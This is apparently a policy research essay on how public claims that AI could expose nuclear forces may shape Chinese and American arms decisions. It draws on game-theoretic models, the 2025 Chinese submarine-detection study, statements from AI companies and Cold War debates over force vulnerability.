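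Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that American weapons are the main cause of China's nuclear expansion. Those weapons improved gradually and fairly openly, and China did not expand its arsenal much after Ronald Reagan announced a large missile defence programme in 1983, or after George W. Bush left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. Zhao argues that Xi Jinping expected American hostility to grow as China caught up, and believed a larger arsenal would make Washington more cautious and respectful. In December 2012, soon after taking power, Xi told the missile force to become "powerful". In 2016 he told it to speed up, and in March 2021, as relations deteriorated, he ordered the armed forces to accelerate work on strategic deterrence.

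Zhao also argues that silos are a poor answer to missile defence, because decoys or manoeuvring missiles would be more cost-effective. But he accepts that large numbers of silos help against a disarming strike, the threat that Fravel and colleagues emphasise. If China thought American sensors might soon find its missile trucks, adding hundreds of hardened targets would be a sensible precaution.

Beijing's public response is also inconclusive. State media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials later denied any significant expansion. Zhao reasons that a government worried about American weapons would have said so, to put pressure on Washington. But a worried government might also have kept quiet to avoid revealing a weakness.

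The two accounts are more similar than they appear. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese sources to argue that since the 1960s the size and shape of China's force have followed its leaders' view of who the main adversary is. If so, a more hostile relationship with the United States could lead to a larger arsenal even if American weapons stayed the same. Zhao himself, in a May 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, calls the Chinese programme "in a sense" a reaction to perceived threats. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether Beijing fears particular American weapons or American power in general.

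None of this isolates the effect of published analysis. If a Chinese strategist cites an American article about accurate missiles, he may be reacting to the article, the missiles or both. Separating the two effects would require records of what Chinese leaders had read when they made their decisions, or a case in which the published argument changed suddenly while the weapons did not. The 2006 dispute over American nuclear primacy comes closer to such a case.

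The limited evidence suggests that published analysis was not a major cause of China's nuclear build-up. According to Zhao, shortly before foreign researchers revealed the silo fields in 2021, senior Chinese experts, some of them military, were arguing that the country's deterrent remained largely credible. Many still don't understand the military reason for the build-up. These experts were the most likely to have read the Western literature, and it had not convinced them that China needed a rapid expansion. China's top leaders made the decision, in a system that had increasingly sidelined the experts. The recent debate over AI could have contributed to the later acceleration, but it can't have started the build-up, because China was already considering important changes by 2014.

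Even if China's motives are mainly political, published analysis could still matter. Zhao cites the Chinese nuclear expert Li Bin, who has long argued that Americans will behave more aggressively if they believe they have nuclear superiority. An American article claiming such superiority might therefore alarm Beijing as a sign of what Americans believe, even if Chinese engineers rejected its calculations.

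The link between publication and arms racing is more visible on the American side. Beijing expected American intelligence to detect the build-up, so the researchers who revealed the silos probably told the Pentagon little it didn't already know. But their disclosure let everyone else debate the build-up. The head of US Strategic Command spoke of a "strategic breakout" the same year, and advocates of a larger American arsenal now point to the Chinese deployments. However, the Pentagon publishes its own estimates of Chinese forces, so much of that debate might have happened anyway.

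### What a warned state can do

A state that believes its weapons are becoming easier to find has a choice of responses, some much more dangerous than others.

| Response | Effect on crisis stability | Effect on arms race stability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quieter submarines, netting and decoys | Good: a first strike is less likely to work | Mostly harmless: the rival's own weapons are as safe as before |
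| More launchers and silos | Usually good, but less so if each missile carries many warheads | Bad: the rival faces more missiles |
| Launch on warning | Bad: a false alarm can start a war | Mixed: it needs few new weapons, but the rival may look for faster ways to strike |
| Delegated launch authority | Bad: more people can start a war by mistake | Mostly harmless: it needs no new weapons |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Bad: using them can look like the start of a first strike | Bad: the rival has reason to build more satellites and similar weapons |

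Russia and China could also guard their missile submarines with sensors in home waters, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours. Those sensors would do little to expose American submarines in the open ocean, so Washington would have less reason to respond.

Building more launchers and silos works in the short term, because an attacker has to add weapons before it can be confident of destroying them all. Pimpale warns that a state behind in AI could lose this race, because each new silo might cost it more than the state ahead in AI would pay to defeat it.

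Launch on warning can look attractive to a frightened government even when it makes nuclear war more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack is 0.1 per cent a year and that launch on warning would halve it. Suppose also that a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years and that, under this policy, the government has a one in fifty chance of firing in response. The policy would cut the yearly risk of war by 0.05 percentage points but add 0.2 points through false alarms, so it would reduce the overall risk only if the chance of attack were above 0.4 per cent. If an alarming article convinced the government that the chance was 0.5 per cent, the government would adopt launch on warning. If the article were wrong, the yearly risk of nuclear war would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 per cent.

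Delegated launch authority allows officers below the national leader to fire if they lose contact with the capital, so an attacker cannot prevent retaliation just by killing the leader or cutting communications. But an officer whose radio fails in a crisis might wrongly conclude that war has begun.

Anti-satellite weapons are especially hard to judge. A state can use them to blind the satellites that search for its launchers, and Fravel and colleagues report that China is relying partly on them, along with cyber and electronic attacks, to counter American missile defence. But the United States also uses satellites to detect missile attacks. If China disabled them to protect its ability to retaliate, Washington could easily conclude that a Chinese first strike was coming.

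Some of the safer responses also take the longest. A navy can take well over a decade to design and build a quieter class of submarine, but a government that already has early-warning satellites can adopt launch on warning by changing its orders.

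## How rival governments read claims made in public

Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a commission that advises the US Congress that the Chinese navy's internal documents already describe its crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to American undersea surveillance, so Chinese naval officers would learn little from an American article making the same point. A government with a competent intelligence service will often know more about a weapon than the outsider who writes about it. But an article can show what people in the rival country believe, and it changes what each government knows about the other's knowledge. Either effect can alter behaviour even if the article contains no new facts about weapons.

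### Why a claim that costs nothing can still inform

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. By Fearon's reasoning, a government should ignore such a message if an honest sender and a liar would both send it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still carry some information when the sender's and listener's interests partly align.

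Suppose the vulnerability of a country's launchers is a number between 0 (safe) and 1 (exposed), with every value equally likely. An expert knows the number, but the government doesn't. The government wants its spending on protection to match the number, while the expert wants it to spend 0.1 more, perhaps because he sells decoys. If the government believed exact figures from him, he would add 0.1 to the true number, so it can't believe them.

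It can believe something vaguer. Suppose he reports "low" whenever the number is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise. The government then spends 0.15 or 0.65, the average of each range. If the true number is exactly 0.3, the expert would like spending of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 he prefers the smaller budget and above it the larger one, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted 0.25 more instead of 0.1, nothing he said would tell the government anything. (The example assumes that losses grow with the square of the error.)

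A report of "low" is more useful than a report of "high" because it narrows the possibilities to a range 0.3 wide, rather than 0.7. People known to lean towards alarm are therefore most informative when they are reassuring.

An American analyst and the Chinese government both want to avoid an accidental nuclear war, but they may disagree about how confident China should feel in a crisis over Taiwan. Beijing therefore has more reason to believe an American who warns that launch on warning could cause an accident than one who promises that Chinese submarines are safe. Much published research is also more credible than a bare assertion, because readers can check the calculations and authors lose standing if they are badly wrong.

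### Facts that both governments already know

When two governments learn the same fact from their spies, it may not become common knowledge, because neither can be sure what the other has learned. An article that both openly read removes most of that doubt.

Suppose a state has secretly developed software that can find most of a rival's launchers. The rival's spies have discovered this, but the state isn't sure whether the rival knows. In a crisis, the state would lose 100 if the rival struck first, 40 if it struck first itself, and nothing if neither struck, so it strikes only if it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 40 per cent. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a rival who knew the launchers were exposed would attack for fear of losing them, and that a rival who didn't know would not attack. If the state thinks the rival is equally likely to know or not, it puts the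 chance of an attack at 30 per cent and waits.

Then a newspaper publishes an accurate account of the software. Neither government learns anything about the launchers, but the state now knows that the rival knows about the software. Its estimate of the danger doubles to 60 per cent, so it strikes. The rival can follow the same reasoning, which gives it a further reason to fire early.

Common knowledge can also calm a crisis. Two governments may each have privately concluded that a disarming strike would fail, yet suspect that the other still thinks one could work. A public study that both sides' engineers accept, such as Sanchez's negative assessment of new submarine detectors, would weaken that suspicion even if neither navy learned anything new about sonar from it.

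Publication also informs people who didn't know about a weakness. A president who learns privately that launchers are exposed can order decoys and tell nobody. Once the weakness is public, legislators and political rivals will want to see a response, but a decoy program works best when it is secret. New missiles are easier to show, though they fix the problem less well. In 2006 an American article claiming U.S. nuclear primacy caused alarm in the Russian press, although Russian planners had their own estimates of American forces.

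### How an outsider can start a conflict

The economists Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), showed how a third party's public message can cause a conflict that the leaders on both sides would rather avoid. In their model, the leaders of countries A and B each choose to be hawkish or dovish. Being hawkish may mean building weapons, sending troops or attacking. It costs a leader an amount c, which the other leader doesn't know. A hawk facing a dove gains an advantage µ, and a dove facing a hawk suffers a loss d. With µ = 2 and d = 6, a leader's payoffs are:

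| | Rival is hawkish | Rival is dovish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader is hawkish | −c | 2 − c |
| Leader is dovish | −6 | 0 |

If the rival is hawkish with probability p, a leader gains 2 − c + 4p by being hawkish instead of dovish, where c is the leader's own loss from being hawkish. Leaders with c below 2 are hawkish whatever they expect, and leaders with c above 6 are always dovish. Those in between are hawkish only if they think the rival is likely enough to be hawkish. Suppose each leader's c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Leaders with c just above 2 become hawkish because they fear facing a leader who is always hawkish. That gives leaders with slightly higher c more reason to be hawkish too, and this continues until c reaches 3.33. Each leader is therefore hawkish one time in three, and both are dovish 44 per cent of the time.

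The model also includes a provocateur in country A, who everyone knows wants A's leader to be hawkish and B's to be dovish. The provocateur knows A's cost and can only send a costless public message.

Provoking B hurts the provocateur unless it makes A's leader turn hawkish, so the provocateur does it only when A's leader is wavering. B's leader knows this and takes the provocation as a sign that A is about to turn hawkish. B therefore turns hawkish too unless its cost of doing so is above 6, which makes the chance of a hawkish response 60 per cent. A's leader learns nothing from the provocation, because it concerns their own state of mind, but can predict B's reaction. Given that 60 per cent chance, A's leader turns hawkish if their own cost is 4.4 or less.

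In this example the provocateur acts when A's cost is between about 3.4 and 4.4, which happens one time in ten. Leaders in that range would have stayed dovish without a provocateur. B also becomes slightly more hawkish when the provocateur stays silent, because it can infer that A's leader is outside that range and so less likely to be dovish. Overall, the chance that both sides are dovish falls from 44 to 36 per cent, and the chance that both are hawkish rises from 11 to 18 per cent. Every type of leader is worse off, including the hawks in A who share the provocateur's aims, because they face a more aggressive rival.

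The leaders would do better if they could agree to ignore the provocation. But a leader who secretly planned to be hawkish would also propose such an agreement, so the other leader would learn nothing from the proposal. A leader who doesn't respond may also look weak. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of the hostage crisis in Iran. If a tough response were worth 3 in popularity to B's leader, the chance of a tough response would rise from 60 to 90 per cent. If it were worth more than 4, there would be no stable outcome in which the leaders ignored the message.

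The model's main real-world case is Pakistan. After September 2001, President Musharraf sent troops to the Afghan border and tried to suppress militant groups. That December, militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised for war, and Musharraf moved his troops to the Indian border. The case fits the model, but an armed attack is a far stronger provocation than a journal article.

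The result also requires each leader to become more hawkish when they expect the other to be hawkish. If leaders instead back down when they expect aggression, a provocateur has no influence but a pacifist does, because a peace rally can signal that A's leader will give way, though it also makes B more hawkish. In a later model, Baliga and Sjöström (2016), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that leaders back down when they expect aggression if conflict is very damaging or moving first brings little advantage.

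Nuclear rivals with secure second strikes meet both of those conditions, so a provocative article should not be able to push them into war. But if leaders believe a claim that AI can find hidden weapons, moving first looks more valuable to them and retaliation looks less terrible. Both changes bring the rivals closer to the situation in which provocation works. Provocation may already work in arms races, because in the earlier example of two states deciding whether to build a new nuclear system, each had more reason to build if it expected the other to.

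A think tank that campaigns for a larger arsenal and employs recent officials fits the provocateur's role fairly well. Foreign readers know what it wants and may assume that it knows which way the president is leaning. If it publishes an urgent call for new weapons while the president is undecided, Beijing could take the timing as a clue. Most researchers fit the role badly, because their knowledge of satellites or sonar gives them no insight into a president's willingness to fight. So many articles appear that Beijing would also learn nothing from the absence of one.

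AI executives are somewhere in between. Some have access to senior officials, but their aims are hard to identify. An executive who says that AI will transform warfare may want military contracts, investment, tighter regulation or restrictions on Chinese competitors, or may just be worried. In the model, everybody knows the sender's aim. An executive's warning could still frighten a foreign government, but mainly because of what it suggests about the technology.

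Provocateurs gain power when foreigners can't tell their actions from those of the country's leaders. Baliga and Sjöström mention the American naval patrols of January 1965, which returned to the Tonkin Gulf to provoke a North Vietnamese attack. The North Vietnamese probably couldn't tell whether top officials in Washington had approved the patrols. Foreign readers of Chinese defence research have a similar problem.

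### The Chinese submarine study of 2025

Meng Hao's study, with its claim that only one submarine in twenty would escape, appeared in a specialist journal in August 2025. Outsiders learned of it mainly from the *South China Morning Post* a month later. Chen reported there that Meng's system builds a live picture of the sea from helicopter-dropped sonar buoys, other underwater sensors, radar, and measurements of water temperature and salt content. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) adds that the system turns this picture into simple instructions for the crew and can adapt when a submarine zigzags or uses decoys or drones. Meng's team hopes future versions will work with drone swarms, surface ships and underwater robots.

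According to DW, the system located its target in about 95 per cent of computer simulations. Chen described the remaining 5 per cent as the submarine's chance of escaping detection and attack. These are different claims, because a navy that has located a submarine still has to follow and sink it.

A serving naval commander and a sea power specialist examined the simulation's assumptions for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Their paper, *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, notes that the simulation relied on several layers of connected active and passive sensors, and presumably needed a good deal of data on the sounds of the target submarines. China would have to install considerable hardware wherever it wanted to hunt, so the method would work mainly in narrow passages or in waters that the Chinese navy already controls. The paper treats the study as support for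 a way of defending nearby seas, and compares that approach to Britain's Atlantic Bastion project.

These conditions matter for nuclear deterrence because American missile submarines can stay in the open ocean, far from any Chinese sensor network. Attack submarines operating near China would be most at risk. RUSI notes that some of these will carry long-range hypersonic missiles, which could endanger China's ability to retaliate if the United States used them together with its nuclear weapons. China may therefore want the sensors partly to protect that ability.

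Other outlets left out most of this when they retold the story. Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines* at least mentioned the simulations below its headline. The German site heise online, citing the Hong Kong newspaper, wrote in *Only 5 percent chance of escape* that effective defence against the system was impossible. In Azerbaijan, Aliyeva (2025), in *China doubts artificial intelligence use in submarines*, wrote that AI might reduce a crew's chances of survival "by up to 5%", which made a system said to leave only a 5 percent chance of escape sound like a minor threat.

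Commentators disagreed about whether to read the study as science, boast or bluff. DW suggested that it might best be read in the context of psychological warfare. It also quoted Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College, who thought AI could help submarine hunters but called a fully networked system optimistic for now. RUSI described the recent Chinese articles as "presumably regime authorised" and thought they sent a clear message that China's defences against submarines in its own waters will eventually be insurmountable.

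The paper was probably ordinary engineering. The same journal had published similar work for years, including a review of how shipboard helicopters hunt submarines, by Zhang, Men and colleagues (2019), and a study of what a decision aid for helicopter crews would need, by Sun, Li and colleagues (2023). Testing such software in simulation is normal work for a helicopter institute. Censors may have allowed the paper because they liked its message, but permission to publish isn't evidence of a plan to deceive. DW raised the possibility of a bluff but offered no evidence that Beijing had planned one.

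The theory of cheap talk suggests that an American admiral should give the claim's 5 per cent figure little weight on its own. China wants American submarines to stay away, so it benefits if the admiral believes the figure, whether or not it is true. The description of the method is more informative because it shows how much equipment China would need, and the American navy can look for that equipment.

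Expert advice to Congress the following winter was fairly calm. In testimony for a US-China Economic and Security Review Commission hearing on undersea competition, Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, described a Chinese plan for a "Transparent Ocean" network with five layers: seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and AI software to combine their data. He thought AI was unlikely to make the ocean transparent, because communicating underwater is so difficult, and judged that the Chinese systems were still in research and prototyping. But he called China's efforts a clear threat to American undersea superiority over time.

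In *Statement for the Record*, Erickson (2026), a professor at the Naval War College, reached a similar conclusion. He listed the Chinese navy's new detection methods, from magnetic sensors on aircraft to satellite radar and instruments for detecting the glow of disturbed sea life. He expected none of them to shift the undersea balance soon, but he thought Chinese submarine hunting would improve substantially in the coming years. He pointed out that China only has to find or hinder a limited number of American submarines in a few key areas near its coast, not search the whole ocean. He also thought China might be weak at combining data from many sensors in real time, and Meng's system depends on that.

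Neither expert discussed Meng's study, so the headlines about it don't seem to have shaped their conclusions. But press accounts of other Chinese research did reach Congress. Horowitz, who warned that public information was limited and his conclusions tentative, relied on a technology news site's account of a paper about a Chinese test of a drone-mounted quantum submarine detector. If journalists garble a study as badly as some garbled Meng's, even careful experts can pass the errors on to legislators. Both men also urged the United States to keep investing in undersea warfare. Chinese research that falls well short of a breakthrough can therefore still strengthen the case for American spending, which Chinese planners will then have to interpret.

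### What people at AI companies have claimed

American AI companies have produced similar claims, with even less detail about sensors. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the approach of superintelligence, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that AI could find nuclear submarines. He had worked at OpenAI, which may give the prediction extra weight with foreign readers. But he wrote that the essay was based on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip" (talk in San Francisco), none of which is a good source on how well a navy's sonar works.

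Amodei was more cautious in January 2026, writing only that powerful AI might devise a way to detect submarines. But his essay opens by saying that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". A reader who takes that literally could easily give the remark about submarines more weight than its wording justifies.

The following month, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) went into more detail in *AI and International Security*. They ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. When the last of twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines went on its first patrol, the science would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of the submarine's life. Pruet and colleagues say the example is not purely speculative. Researchers have long tried to use AI to pick out the magnetic traces of submarines, and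 generative AI is showing promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could lead to more practical magnetic detectors. They add that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

The scenario is useful as a warning about long planning cycles, but it is weak evidence that submarines will become detectable. A submarine's magnetic trace fades so quickly with distance that ten times as much research might produce a useful detector or might only confirm that one is impractical. The scenario gives no way to tell which. Pruet and colleagues avoid predicting dates or final capabilities.

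A foreign intelligence officer might find the paper's interviews with senior national security figures more valuable than its scenario. None of the interviewees expressed confidence in predicting what AI would do. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that many American officials are as unsure as their Chinese counterparts, and that the AI companies' predictions are not official policy.

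The companies also resemble the expert who wants the government to spend a little too much, because they benefit when investors and officials think AI is powerful. They might therefore give the same warnings whether their models were very capable or much less so. An executive's announcement that the company's best model was no help in finding submarines would deserve more attention because it would go against the company's interest. Executives' knowledge of their unreleased models also covers only part of what a submarine hunt requires.

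Chinese and Russian leaders keep their assessments private, so outsiders have to guess how seriously they take public claims about AI threats to deterrence. One Western analyst, writing for IAPS, guesses that China's awareness of AI will grow greatly but that its establishment may still struggle to accept futuristic ideas about decisive advantages. A Chinese planner who dismissed claims that AI will expose submarines would still have to consider whether Washington believed them, and could look for evidence in what Washington buys. The United States still plans to build all twelve Columbia-class submarines, which suggests that its navy doesn't expect submarines to become easy to find soon.

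## Cold War vulnerability debates held in public

Cold War governments are easier to study than today's because archives, memoirs and smuggled documents show some of what Washington and Moscow knew at the time. American experts were then arguing in public about vulnerable nuclear forces, and four of their debates, between 1958 and 1983, resemble the present one. None ended in nuclear war, so they can't settle whether publication made war more likely, but they can show whether forces became safer or larger afterwards and whether leaders became more afraid.

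### Bombers on the ground

In 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND how to choose overseas bases for its nuclear bombers. The Air Force planned to move them in a crisis from about 30 bases at home to some 70 abroad. Albert Wohlstetter led the study. Its report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), compared bases by their distance from targets, from supplies, from favourable entry points into Soviet airspace and from Soviet airfields. The Soviets could attack the foreign bases with little effort and destroy many bombers before they took off.

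*Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), an admiring edition of papers by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, describes the results. The team's first report, a Top Secret paper of March 1953, recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly for refuelling. The Air Force agreed later that year. A secret follow-up study, finished in 1956, proposed more than 50 further measures, including putting missiles in underground silos and "fail-safe", under which bombers take off on an uncertain warning but turn back unless they receive an order to attack.

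Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, then took the argument to the public, and *Foreign Affairs* printed a shorter version in January 1959. He disputed the belief that a handful of hydrogen bombs would deter anyone. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough even against 10,000 Soviet missiles. Wohlstetter replied that if the ten bombers sat in separate shelters, each able to withstand anything except a hit that put it inside the crater, the chance of even one surviving would be about one in a million. With a thousand missiles aimed at each shelter, a success rate of less than 2 per cent per missile is enough to produce that result.

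A bomber that survived a first strike would still have to receive its orders, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy a sheltered target. If it had an 80 per cent chance of surviving and an 80 per cent chance at each of the four later steps, it would succeed only about one time in three. Wohlstetter concluded that deterrence in the 1960s would be possible but hard.

Wohlstetter also gave an example of how secrecy can mislead an outside expert. Patrick Blackett, a Nobel-winning British physicist with wartime experience of military planning, had written in 1956 that a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile seemed unlikely. American engineers had already found a way to make one, and Blackett's error undid much of his case that bomber bases were safe. Wohlstetter still thought public information could support his own main conclusions.

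American officials learned little from the article, since they had been reading Wohlstetter's secret reports for years. Soviet leaders knew they could not yet carry out the missile attack he described. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile went on duty in January 1960, and it had only two in place at the end of that year.

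The evidence that the secret studies made American forces safer is strong, because the Air Force changed its plans soon after receiving them. The evidence that Wohlstetter's article did so is weaker. Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official under Kennedy, writes in the Zarate and Sokolski volume that Kennedy took up Wohlstetter's ideas when he sped up production of Minuteman missiles in silos and Polaris missiles on submarines. But Enthoven was a friend of Wohlstetter's, both programmes already existed, and Wohlstetter had warned that orders might not reach the submarines. In *Meeting the Challenges of the New Nuclear Age* (Brooks, Gavin and Arbatov 2018), the historian Francis Gavin calls Bruce Kuklick's critique of the strategists' ideas and influence convincing. The article probably gave Kennedy a good public reason for a policy he had several other reasons to adopt.

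### The missile gap

Wohlstetter's critics could blame him for the missile gap scare, the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles. In late 1957 the CIA had expected 100 Soviet missiles by 1960, and Air Force intelligence 500.

But the scare began before the article. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and newspapers soon reported the contents of the Gaither Report, a secret study for President Eisenhower that called for much heavier defence spending. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy (1958) predicted that the balance would very probably favour the Soviet Union heavily between 1960 and 1964. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), official estimates contributed to the scare, but it arose from the shock of Soviet progress in missiles and space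 flight. The agency had an interest in playing down its own part, but the dates support its account.

Some readers used Wohlstetter's argument to ask for more weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, published in February 1959, endorsed his reasoning and concluded that American strength "must be overwhelming". Wohlstetter had written nearly the opposite, that it was a mistake to see the problem as one of matching or exceeding the enemy's numbers. He repeated the objection around 1960 in comments on Kennedy's speeches, explaining that a count of missiles before an attack doesn't show how many would be left to retaliate. Zarate and Sokolski reprint those comments. Kennedy kept talking about the missile gap, in at least nine campaign speeches according to *Where the Missile Gap Went*, a press article in the CIA's files.

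Better information about Soviet missiles was secret and incomplete. A U.S. Department of Defense history records that the official estimate projected 35 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 a year later. In April 1960 a small group of intelligence officers reported finding only one operational site. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that satellite photographs settled the matter only in late 1961, when the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced the American lead. Until then, no outsider could have disproved the missile gap, because any evidence against it was classified and officials were not free to disclose it.

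In the 1960s the United States made its nuclear forces much larger by building Minuteman missiles, and safer by putting those missiles in silos, as Wohlstetter had recommended. Fear of a missile gap probably contributed more to the growth than his article did.

Wohlstetter's readers in government ignored one of his warnings. The United States was about to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, above ground and close to the Soviet Union. He pointed out that missiles that could not survive an attack would be useful only for striking first, so they would tend to provoke a war rather than deter one. The United States still put Jupiters in Turkey, and in 1962 Kennedy secretly promised to remove them as part of the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

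### The argument over missile defence

In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, announced a limited system of anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to protect American cities against China. Rathjens and Kaysen, two former government advisers, attribute the decision partly to President Johnson's fear that Republicans would attack him in the 1968 election for having no defence.

Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, physicists who had both worked on nuclear weapons, replied in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Above the atmosphere, they explained, a light balloon travels exactly like a heavy warhead because no air slows it. An attacker can therefore surround each warhead with balloons or clouds of wire, and the defence must either shoot at everything or wait until the air separates the light objects from the heavy ones. By then the defence has only seconds left and can protect only a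 small area. A nuclear explosion high above the defender's radar could also blind it. Garwin and Bethe expected the limited system, at about $5 billion, to create demand for a heavy one costing $40 billion or more, which the Soviet Union would answer with more missiles.

The American government already knew all of this. Johnson had asked his past and present science advisers in January 1967 whether a defence against a Soviet attack would work, and they said it wouldn't. Soviet missile engineers also understood decoys. The article mainly informed senators, journalists and people living near the proposed sites.

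Both sides reasoned loosely in the debate that followed. Time's *The ABM* quotes Jerome Wiesner, a former White House science adviser and a leading opponent of the system, admitting that both camps lacked vital data: "So we just pick some numbers that seem rational". Wildavsky (1969), in *The Politics of ABM*, observed that the two sides had swapped views on nuclear deterrence. Its long-time defenders began to question it because they wanted missile defences, while former sceptics became its firmest supporters. President Nixon moved most of the planned interceptors away from cities to protect missile silos, and in August 1969 his version survived a 50–50 Senate vote.

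Three years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two missile-defence sites with 100 interceptors at each. Emanuel Adler, in a 1992 article, and Matthew Evangelista, in his book *Unarmed Forces* (1999), argued that scientists had helped persuade the Soviet government to limit missile defences. In their account, American experts worked out in the early 1960s why defences could speed up an arms race. (Brooks, a former American arms negotiator, traces much of modern arms control to a study group that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences convened in 1960.) They then explained the idea to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings of scientists from both blocs that began in 1957, and in a smaller group led by Paul Doty of Harvard. Soviet scientists with access to their leaders passed it on.

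When Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defence at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, they did not persuade the Soviet scientists. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still thought it absurd to object to a weapon that protected people. The following month Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the leadership supporting a joint halt to missile defences and asked to publish an article about it. The leadership refused to let him publish, but agreed to talks a year later.

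Three objections weaken the claim. McNamara made the same argument to Kosygin at their 1967 meeting in Glassboro, New Jersey, so the idea reached the Soviet leadership without help from scientists. The Soviet government also had practical reasons to stop. Its defences around Moscow were disappointing, new American missiles with several warheads each would soon overwhelm them, and the Senate vote had raised the prospect of an expensive race against American electronics. Soviet leaders may also have signed without accepting the theory. Among the two countries' lasting differences, Brooks lists how each understands strategic stability. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) likewise argues that each side used its own version of "stability" to promote its aims in the later START treaty.

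Historians have good evidence that the scientists met, argued and in some cases changed their minds. The evidence that Soviet scientists then influenced the Politburo depends heavily on memoirs and interviews. The meetings probably made the treaty easier to reach by making its logic familiar to Soviet officials, but the two governments might well have agreed without them. The private conversations probably mattered more in Moscow than anything in *Scientific American*. Publication helped by giving both groups of scientists calculations they could check.

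### The window of vulnerability

The treaty left missile silos almost undefended. The single American ABM site, in North Dakota, became fully operational in September 1975, and the House of Representatives voted within a week to close it. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was deploying large new missiles with up to ten warheads each, and some Americans feared these could destroy the American silos in a single attack.

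Paul Nitze did most to publicise that fear. He had helped to write the Gaither Report and had negotiated with the Soviet Union on arms control until 1974, so readers assumed he knew the secret figures. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, describes his January 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*, in which he argued that the Soviet Union didn't regard nuclear war as unthinkable. He argued that its missiles could destroy American ones in their silos and that its civil defence programme would limit the damage from American retaliation.

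Nitze supported this with graphs comparing the two arsenals' throw-weight, the total load their missiles can carry, before and after an exchange in which each side attacked the other's weapons. The Soviet lead grew after the exchange. By 1979, when he was campaigning against the SALT II arms treaty, he and his allies were warning that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of America's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own. An American president would then have mainly bombers and submarine missiles, which were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. He would have to choose between giving in and attacking Soviet cities, which would lead to the loss of American ones.

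The predicted losses depended heavily on accuracy. Suppose that a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 400 metres, that half of all warheads land within 200 metres of their target, and that 80 per cent of missiles work. One warhead then has a 75 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and two from different missiles have a 94 per cent chance. Out of 1,000 American missiles, about 60 would survive. If half the warheads land within 400 metres instead of 200, the chance for one warhead falls to 40 per cent, and 360 missiles survive. (The numbers are invented, but the formula is the standard one.)

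Critics attacked other assumptions too. The calculation treats each miss as independent, but neither country had ever fired missiles over the North Pole, and an unexpected pull of gravity on that route might carry every warhead off target in the same direction. The first explosion over a silo could destroy the second warhead on its way in. The Soviet Union would also have to trust that the United States would not launch its missiles on warning. Above all, a president who had lost every silo would still have thousands of warheads at sea. He might not see the attack as limited, since fallout from a strike on the silos alone could kill between 2 and 20 million Americans, according to a 1979 estimate by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

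Soviet officials denied that they were seeking the ability to disarm the United States. Arms Control Wonk's *Nothing New Beneath The Sun* (2008) quotes the Russian arms expert Pavel Podvig as saying that these denials had almost no effect on the American debate. A Soviet government that intended to attack would have issued the same denials. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) pointed out that the idea of a "window" was purely Western and that nobody could cite a Soviet authority for it.

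In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Podvig (2008) used Soviet records that became available after the Cold War to show that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet missile force. The window had never existed, and he found strong evidence that the Soviet Union had neither a plan nor the means to fight and win a nuclear war. Soviet commanders knew this in the 1970s, but American intelligence did not. Nitze's error was therefore partly the government's, and his articles made it more frightening and spread it more widely.

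### A missile without a home

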